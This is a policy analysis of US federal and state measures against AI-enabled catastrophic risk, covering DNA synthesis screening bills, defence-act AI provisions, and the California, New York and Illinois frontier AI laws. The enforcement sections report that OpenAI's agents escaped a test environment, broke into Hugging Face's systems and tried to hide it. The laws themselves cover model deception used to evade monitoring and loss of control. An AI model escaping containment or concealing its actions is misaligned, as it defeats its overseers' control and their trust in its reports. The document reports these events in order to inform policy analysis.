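The sponsors introduced the bill on 19 December 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, so it had no realistic chance of passing. Romney, who was about to retire from the Senate, hoped it would be a starting point for discussion with the incoming administration. None of the five sponsors had to defend the bill in a mark-up or against serious lobbying, so their sponsorship is weaker evidence of support than it looks.

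### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Other legislators looked at the materials an attacker might need. Laboratories routinely buy synthetic DNA from companies that make it to order. Many of these companies compare each order with sequences known to be dangerous and check who the customer is. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that private groups developed screening software in the mid-2000s and that the government's first guidance, in 2010, was voluntary. Mehta and Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security report that by 2024 the major companies commonly screened orders but smaller ones did so inconsistently.

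Members of Congress had raised the subject before Amodei testified. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, wrote to the executive branch about AI and biosecurity in October 2022, and senators and representatives introduced two sets of bills on DNA synthesis the week before his testimony. Those bills did not become law. In 2024 the Biden administration used its own authority to require recipients of federal research money to buy synthetic DNA from companies that screened orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that policy within 90 days.

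They took 15 months longer than that. The new policy, issued on 5 November 2026, requires recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). Suppliers must verify their customers and report suspicious orders. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, will test the screening software. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

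It does not cover buyers who take no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* cites an estimate that a quarter of US research on human pathogens is done without federal funding. Someone planning an attack would also have no reason to seek that funding. Covering these buyers properly requires a statute.

The *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), which Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced in Congress in January 2026, would do this. Mehta and Hopkins describe it as the first bipartisan bill to require screening in the private sector. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules for every company that sells synthetic DNA, or machines for making it, to people in the United States. The main requirements are:

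- Companies must screen orders against a government list of dangerous sequences and verify that customers are legitimate.
- Auditors must check the companies' work, including by posing as bad customers at random intervals.
- Officials must be able to add sequences to the list quickly and must review the rules at least every two years.
- Violators are liable for up to $500,000 if they are individuals and $750,000 if they are companies.

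The rules would exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks and let companies offer faster reviews to universities with good records. The penalties are far below the minimum of $1 million a day in S. 2938, although a $750,000 penalty could still ruin a small supplier. The enforcement clause also refers to a grace period in a subparagraph that does not exist, an error that could cause trouble in court.

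The bill would also require the White House science office to assess federal biosecurity oversight within 90 days. The office would determine which agencies have relevant powers, whether they use them effectively, and where gaps or overlaps remain. It would then start carrying out a plan to fix the problems. Such a review looks useful because, according to Mehta and Hopkins, staff and budget cuts had stalled biosecurity work at the health department.

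The bill does not contain the words "artificial intelligence", but its supporters connect it to AI. Rocco, in *Cotton, Klobuchar Intro Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act*, reports an endorsement from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, which presents the bill as a response to concern that AI makes it easier for malicious people to design and obtain dangerous sequences. Leaving AI out of the text may have helped the bill, because legislators who oppose any regulation of AI can vote for it without contradicting themselves.

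A less demanding bill has advanced further. The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029), from Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, and Rich McCormick, a Georgia Republican, would have NIST research better screening methods, bring companies, universities and nonprofits together to agree on best practices, and develop guidelines for managing risks in engineering biology, including those from the use of AI. It authorises $5 million a year for five years and does not require companies to screen orders. According to the Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), the House passed it without a recorded vote on 20 July 2026, after a short debate in which nobody spoke against it. Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, told members that the bill "does not create a new regulatory regime".

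H.R. 3029 went to the Senate the next day, according to BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025), and had not become law by early December. S. 3741 was also still pending. So was H.R. 10197, a bipartisan House bill on DNA synthesis security. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026) lists it as introduced on 31 August and referred to the Energy and Commerce Committee. In November the Nuclear Threat Initiative urged the sponsors to merge the two bills and aim for enactment early in the next Congress, which suggests it did not expect either to pass in this one.

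### Why screening attracts both parties

Screening bills have unusual industry support. Mehta and Hopkins name Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks among the companies that have endorsed them. Companies that already screen bear a cost that less careful competitors avoid, and a general rule would remove that disadvantage. Industry support is also a reason for some caution, because large firms can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones and might shape the rules to suit themselves. S. 3741 partly addresses this concern by offering technical assistance to companies that ask for it.

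Senators who oppose AI safety rules often argue that such rules would help China, but supporters of DNA screening present it as part of keeping the American biotechnology industry ahead. Senator Tom Cotton's office promised "American leadership in biosecurity" in *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), and Salinas told the House that consumers had to trust American products if the industry was to stay on top. The House Science Committee took a similar line when it titled a hearing *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity: Securing U.S. Leadership in a Global Race*.

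The Trump administration's AI Action Plan generally put removing barriers ahead of safety rules, but it also endorsed gene synthesis screening (Washington Examiner, *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*). In June 2026, researchers, technologists, national security experts and former White House officials signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening. HEAL Security's *Open Letter* (2026) says the idea is widely seen as "both pro-AI and pro-safety".

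### Regulating the model or the DNA

The Romney bill would reduce the danger by regulating AI models, and S. 3741 would do so through DNA screening. A rule for AI models can address several kinds of weapon at once, whereas DNA screening does not address chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, or an attacker who can obtain a pathogen some other way. The DNA bills would therefore leave the law on chemical weapons unchanged.

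A reviewer of models has to decide how much help is too much, and the studies of novices have not settled that question. A company that screens DNA orders does not have to answer it, because it needs to know what the customer has ordered and who the customer is. It does not matter whether the customer got advice from a frontier model, a stolen copy of one, or a textbook. Amodei's warning that bad actors would escape any rule for responsible developers is therefore a strong argument for controlling the physical step as well. Screening would also be worth having if the sceptics are right that AI adds little, since people could misuse synthetic DNA before chatbots existed.

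AI tools may make it easier to design sequences that screening misses because they do not resemble anything on a list, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that list-based policies could quickly become obsolete. S. 3741 partly addresses this through fast-track additions, reviews every two years and NIST research on predicting what an unfamiliar sequence does. Whether these measures are enough will depend on how fast the design tools improve and how well Congress funds the agency.

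National rules also leave out much of the world. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers have screening that outsiders can identify. S. 3741 would still have some effect abroad because it would apply to foreign companies that sell to American customers. Mehta and Hopkins put the US share of worldwide purchases at 30–40%. They think American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, because a supplier that has to screen for one market may screen for all of them.

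If Congress could pass only one of the two, S. 3741 would be the safer choice, because its value depends less on disputed forecasts. But auditing DNA suppliers would not give the government the practice that Amodei hoped for. Reviewing models for weapons risks would, because the government could later use the same staff, methods and access to test for loss of control.

### The defence acts and the AGI committee

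The annual National Defense Authorization Act, which sets policy for the armed forces, is one of the few bills that Congress passes every year. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act. None of the AI provisions highlighted in the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) deals specifically with AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons. One directs the National Security Agency to write guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states, a danger Amodei had raised. The act does not require companies to follow that guidance.

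The act also creates a body to prepare for AGI. In July 2025 Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to establish an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee" at the Defense Department. Congress included a version of the bill in the defence act and renamed the body the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) reproduces the final text. The deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff lead the committee, whose members also include the second-ranking officers of most of the services.

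The committee must write a policy for evaluating and adopting AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including those that approach or reach AGI, and for limiting their risks. It must forecast the technologies that could lead to them, study what adversaries are doing, and propose defences against their use of advanced AI. Its strategy must also cover people's ability to override AI systems, which is closely related to loss of control, at least within the armed forces. The act does not define AGI, as Lawfare notes, so the officials can decide what counts as AGI.

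The Defense Department had to set up the committee by 1 April 2026, and the deputy secretary must report its findings to Congress by 31 January 2027 and publish the unclassified part. The committee expires at the end of 2027. Basumallik and colleagues see a risk that it will become a formality. The act gives it no staff or budget of its own and requires only one meeting every three months, so it might meet three or four times before the report is due. In March, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked for a briefing on the department's plans. As of 30 June, no public document showed whether the committee existed.

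Another section of the act requires the department to develop a standard framework for assessing the AI models it uses. The framework is due in June 2027, and the department has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year in the department and is not still in research or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the most powerful systems might have only a few users. S. 2938 has much the same gap, because it does not cover models that a developer uses only internally.

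Congress assigned these duties to a department whose leaders wanted to move quickly on AI. In a January 2026 memo on AI strategy, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A committee of senior officers who have other jobs may find it hard to argue the opposite.

The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027 was not yet law in early December 2026. Basumallik and colleagues report that the versions under discussion that summer covered autonomous weapons, the purchase of AI systems and the AI capabilities of adversaries. The House passed its bill on 22 July, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text on 8 December. The House committee's text of that date, titled the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, includes a pilot programme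 on data security for AI systems. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the two chambers still had differences to settle.

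## Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws of a kind that Congress has only debated. California's has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois's takes effect in two stages, the second in January 2028. All three require the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to report certain serious incidents. None lets the state block a model because it is dangerous. Legislators in California and New York had approved stricter bills that prohibited developers from releasing models with unreasonable risks, but both governors rejected that prohibition.

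### SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the bill targeted models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist", which would cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. The committee's analysis began with an open letter from current and former OpenAI employees, who wrote that AI companies had financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

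The final bill combined the $100 million figure with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft, and build in a way to shut it down completely. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. It would have had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm and could not have released a model that still posed an unreasonable risk. From 2026, outside auditors would have checked compliance every year.

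The shutdown requirement alarmed people who publish model weights, because developers cannot switch off copies that others have downloaded. Wiener amended the bill so that the requirement applied only to copies the developer controlled. Developers could then comply, but a shutdown would not stop copies of a dangerous model that others had already downloaded.

The bill's enforcement provisions also changed several times. The April 2024 text, the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), would have created a Frontier Model Division in the state's technology department, funded by fees, to review developers' annual certifications. Later amendments dropped the division and relied on the attorney general, who could sue if a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The penalty could reach 10% of the cost of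 the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, that meant up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, on top of any damages.

Supporters included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another prominent AI researcher. Wiener argued that his bill would only hold large developers to their public promises to test their models. After winning some amendments, Anthropic judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI opposed the bill and said that the federal government should handle frontier safety. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that the bill would hurt academic research and open-source development. Eight of California's members of Congress also intervened against the state bill, a move that *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first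 rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) calls unusual.

Much of the argument was about how responsible a developer should be for what other people do with its model. Opponents thought it unfair to hold the maker of a general-purpose tool responsible for other people's crimes. Supporters replied that the bill required only reasonable care, which ordinary negligence law might already require. Opponents had a point that nobody knew what reasonable care meant for a frontier model, and a company might have found out only by losing a lawsuit. But courts normally define a duty of care through such lawsuits, and the alternative was for legislators to write detailed technical rules that would soon be out of date.

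The Senate passed the bill 32–1 in May 2024, and the Assembly passed an amended version in August by roughly three to one. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not consider whether people would use a model in a high-risk setting.

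### What SB 53 kept and dropped

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to write a policy framework for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Li co-led the group. Its *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* favoured transparency, outside assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Wiener based his next bill, SB 53, on those ideas.

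SB 53 kept the 10^26 threshold, the written safety plan and the plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute. It dropped the shutdown requirement, the duty of reasonable care and the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks. The act mentions due care only in its opening findings, which do not bind companies. There, legislators observe that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

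In mid-2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection amended the bill to require annual third-party audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The committee presented this requirement as a way to carry out the expert advice Newsom had commissioned. The final law is weaker than that advice on this point, because it only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

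The California Legislature's floor analysis, *Artificial intelligence models*, lists three advocacy groups as sponsors of SB 53: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. The Senate passed an early version 37–0. After the Assembly added the transparency duties, the Senate passed the final version 29–8 on 13 September 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*.

Trade groups were still unhappy. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association told Stateline, a state government news service, that the bill was "overly prescriptive and burdensome" and "untethered to measurable standards". The second complaint is fair, because SB 53 has no test of whether a safety plan is good enough.

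Newsom signed the bill exactly one year after his veto. His earlier objection to focusing on large models is hard to reconcile with this decision, because SB 53 uses the same training threshold as the vetoed bill and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. But SB 53 requires much less of those companies, which probably explains his change of mind better than which models it covers. He called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

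### SB 53 as enacted

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains, or has started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

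Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The statute therefore explicitly covers loss of control, and its high thresholds exclude trivial cases that S. 2938's definition would include. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

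Large developers must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what it does if the model has them, how it protects unreleased weights, how it uses outside assessors, and how it responds to incidents. The company must follow its framework and review it every year. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

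Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law recognises these kinds of incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
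- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only the deception clause covers incidents that have not yet hurt anyone. If someone stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under this law until someone died or was injured as a result. The reporting requirement therefore mostly covers harm that has already happened, although an early warning system should cover near misses.

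California's law does better on models that a company uses only internally. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. Every three months, the developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of those risks. But the developer may choose "another reasonable schedule", and the public never sees the summaries because the law exempts them from public records requests.

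The whistleblower rules protect employees who tell the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But these protections cover only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

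Only the attorney general can enforce the reporting and publication duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The penalties apply only to large developers, for which $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue. A start-up that trained a frontier model would have to report incidents, but the act sets no fine for failing to do so.

Legislators anticipated that the threshold would become outdated. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but it cannot change them itself.

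### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, while California was still amending SB 53. The original version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), was much closer to SB 1047. It prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Fines could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as SB 1047 would have allowed for a model that cost $100 million. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction.

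The original bill also addressed a weakness of compute thresholds. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation, and get similar abilities with far less computation. The bill therefore covered models distilled from frontier models if the computation for the distilled model cost more than $5 million.

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, urged Governor Kathy Hochul to veto the RAISE Act. She signed it on 19 December 2025, only after legislators agreed to change it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In her signing memorandum, she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI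 Developers* (2026). She signed the agreed amendments in March 2026, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026).

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026) repealed the original article and replaced it with a near copy of California's law. It removed the ban on deploying models with unreasonable risks, the distillation rule and the attorney general's express power to seek an injunction. It also lowered the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

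New York still improved on California's law in a few respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The period begins once they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and charge large developers for its costs. The office can also write rules, including extra reporting requirements, so New York can adapt the scheme without new legislation. However, the New York law has no whistleblower section.

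Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the new office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The company only has to name its owners, offices and contacts and pay its share of the costs. This is weaker than a licence because the office cannot reject a company for having unsafe models. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, which is a small amount for a large developer.

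The delayed start date may have been the most important change in practice. The original act would have taken effect in March 2026, 90 days after becoming law, but the amended act starts on 1 January 2027. Under the original, reportable incidents included a frontier model acting on its own "other than at the request of a user", or a critical failure of technical controls, if the event was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face break-in of summer 2026 would probably have met that definition if the models involved counted as operating in New York. OpenAI would then have had three days to report it.

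### Illinois adds an audit

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The state House passed it unanimously in late May (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). At the signing, he said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to because many of them were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported.

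The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definitions of frontier model, large developer and catastrophic risk as California's law. It combines New York's 72-hour reporting deadline, disclosure statement and fines with whistleblower protections modelled on California's. Reports go to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

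It also requires annual independent audits of large developers, which the law firm Wilson Sonsini says is a first for a state AI law. The auditor must have relevant technical expertise and no financial interest in the company. The company pays the auditor's fee but may not make it depend on the result. The company must also provide unredacted versions of its published documents and any other material reasonably necessary for the audit, although it can require the auditor to read them on the company's premises and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

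The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including the duty to follow its own framework. The law does not require the auditor to assess the framework's quality. A company with weak commitments could therefore receive an excellent report, and readers might mistake that for a judgement that its models are safe. Even so, an auditor who can see internal test results can judge much better than the public whether the company does what it claims.

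Under the Illinois law, the disclosure statement and whistleblower protections apply from 1 January 2027, and the framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm thinks the three state laws are already a national standard in practice, because developers release the same models everywhere. Congress could end this by overriding the laws.

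### The first year of enforcement

California's SB 53 was the only one of the three laws in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, and it did not require a report. State officials said the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho. That is consistent with the law's text, since nobody died or was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception clause comes closest to applying, because the agents tried to hide what they had done. But the clause excludes deception in a test designed to elicit it, and the agents had started in a test environment. It also requires evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk, which a company could dispute.

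Wiener said that the state should have adopted his original bill, SB 1047. His case is reasonable, since the bill would have required companies to report a model's autonomous misbehaviour if it showed an increased risk of critical harm, even when no disaster followed. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

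In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI might have violated SB 53 with its latest model releases. OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and the group said it had not done so (Forlini 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). No court has upheld the allegation, but SB 53 was written for this sort of case, because a large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks the law.

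California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in August. He served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General's office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). His office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law, and Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026) quotes him as "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

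In mid-November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit accuses OpenAI of deceptive claims about safety and calls the company a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance is an old legal doctrine covering conduct that interferes with the rights of the whole community. Neither the deception claim nor the nuisance claim depends on SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so Bonta can pursue conduct that the new reporting duty does not cover.

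Outsiders cannot yet tell how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53, because the reports are confidential. The Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised totals each year, starting in January 2027.

### Whether disclosure changes anything

Critics say that laws like SB 53 only write down what companies already do, and the legislators more or less agreed. The findings in both the California and New York acts state that the major developers already wrote and published frontier AI frameworks as a voluntary best practice. The legislators objected that some developers' disclosures were inconsistent or insufficient.

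California's SB 53 allows fines against large developers that don't follow their own safety frameworks, which addresses the common objection that companies can break voluntary promises without penalty. It also allows fines for materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though this power is less novel because California could already sue companies for deceiving consumers. The duty to publish adds more, because it requires companies that might otherwise have said little about their safety practices to make claims that prosecutors and others can check.

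The law's force is limited because each company writes the standard that the state will hold it to, and can weaken that standard as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law also gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague commitments. If the Midas Project is right, OpenAI is exposed to liability because it promised specific assessments, and a company that had promised less would be less exposed. A false statement is not a violation if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances.

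Critics are right that these laws require little of a careful company beyond what it was already doing. The laws matter more for a company that has grown careless, perhaps because a competitor is about to release a better model, and wants to drop a costly test without telling anyone. A $1 million fine is unlikely to deter such a company, but a public finding that it lied about safety might, especially if it has investors and business customers to reassure.

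The state also has to find out that a statement is false. Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, the attorneys general will learn this mainly from employees, watchdog groups and accidents.

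## The FRONTIER Act and the dispute over state laws

Republicans in Congress tried and failed in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, without offering federal rules in exchange. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which three Republicans and three Democrats introduced in the House in July 2026, proposed federal safety duties for frontier developers in exchange for barring states from imposing similar duties. By December, the bill's leading Democrat had dropped the limits on states in a new version, which her Republican partner had not joined.

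### The attempts of 2025

House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into the budget bill they passed in May 2025. In July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. The moratorium would have blocked laws like California's SB 53, which the state legislature was still considering.

In November, Republicans were again seeking support for language to override state AI laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). That month, President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, 2026). On 11 December he signed an executive order telling the White House science office to recommend a federal law that would override state laws that conflict with his AI policy (Mitchell, *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, 2026).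 The order also told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

The administration also pressured state legislators. In 2026, Utah Republican Doug Fiefia sponsored a frontier AI bill. It died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then unseated a sitting state senator despite the White House's opposition to his bill, though voters may have had other reasons to choose him.

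Jung argued that overriding state laws would require a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved. Supporters would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, including some from Democrats, and federal safety rules were the obvious thing to offer them.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made that offer on 4 June 2026. With two more members from each party, they released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Trump had ordered voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models days earlier, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

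Parts of the draft had little to do with catastrophic risk. One section, for example, would have funded research on teaching schoolchildren about AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The frontier provisions would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and risk reports, and to hire an "independent verification organisation", a licensed private body, to check their compliance. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed US AI Safety Institute, would have certified these bodies.

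In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years. They could still have regulated AI after its release, including through laws on deepfakes and rules that make chatbots identify themselves, according to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, an analysis that largely supports the draft.

In this trade, the federal duties applied to a few large companies, but the limits on states applied to every model, frontier or not. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that requires companies to disclose summaries of their training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That law has more to do with copyright and privacy than with catastrophic risk.

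The consumer group Public Citizen called the draft a "disastrous proposal", according to Gizmodo's *New bipartisan legislation takes a big step forward in restricting state regulation*. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, said overriding state laws was a "non-starter". The White House wanted a single national standard but was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

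### Who H.R. 9925 covers

On 23 July, seven weeks after releasing the draft, the same six members introduced a shorter bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which deals only with frontier AI. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed out that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026).

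The bill sorts developers into three tiers, based on computation, revenue and spending on AI development. Developers in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below them.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
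| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo a yearly compliance audit; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its safeguards are adequate |

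The spending test is new, and a developer must pass both it and the revenue test to count as large. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, welcomes the spending test as a way to cover laboratories with modest revenue and enormous costs, such as Safe Superintelligence, led by Ilya Sutskever. But a laboratory with no products could spend $5 billion and stay in the lowest tier because it had not earned $50 million, unless interest on its investors' money counts as revenue.

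A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would run most of the scheme. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by regulation, for example if 10^26 operations became ordinary, but could not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computation, only Congress could extend the law to those models.

### Catastrophic risk and reporting

H.R. 9925 takes most of its definition of catastrophic risk from California's SB 53, including the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The bill adds cyber weapons to California's list of weapons. It excludes information that people could easily find elsewhere, as well as lawful activity by the federal government.

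The FRONTIER Act's reporting duty is much broader than California's. Developers would have to report any unauthorised access to a model's weights and any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt. They would have 72 hours to report after having good reason to believe an incident had occurred, compared with 15 days in the June draft. The 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury is the same as California's.

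OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in under H.R. 9925, since its agents had escaped from their test environment. This is not certain because the bill does not define loss of control. S. 2938 does define it, but so broadly that the term includes trivial disobedience. The Under Secretary could presumably offer guidance on H.R. 9925, but a company that wanted to avoid a report could still argue that an incident did not qualify as loss of control.

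Every frontier developer would have to publish a report before or when it released a new or substantially modified model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, any restrictions, and the developer's risk assessments and their results. However, it would need to include only assessments made under the developer's safety framework. The smaller developers in the lowest tier would not need a framework, so they could comply with a report that contained no risk assessment.

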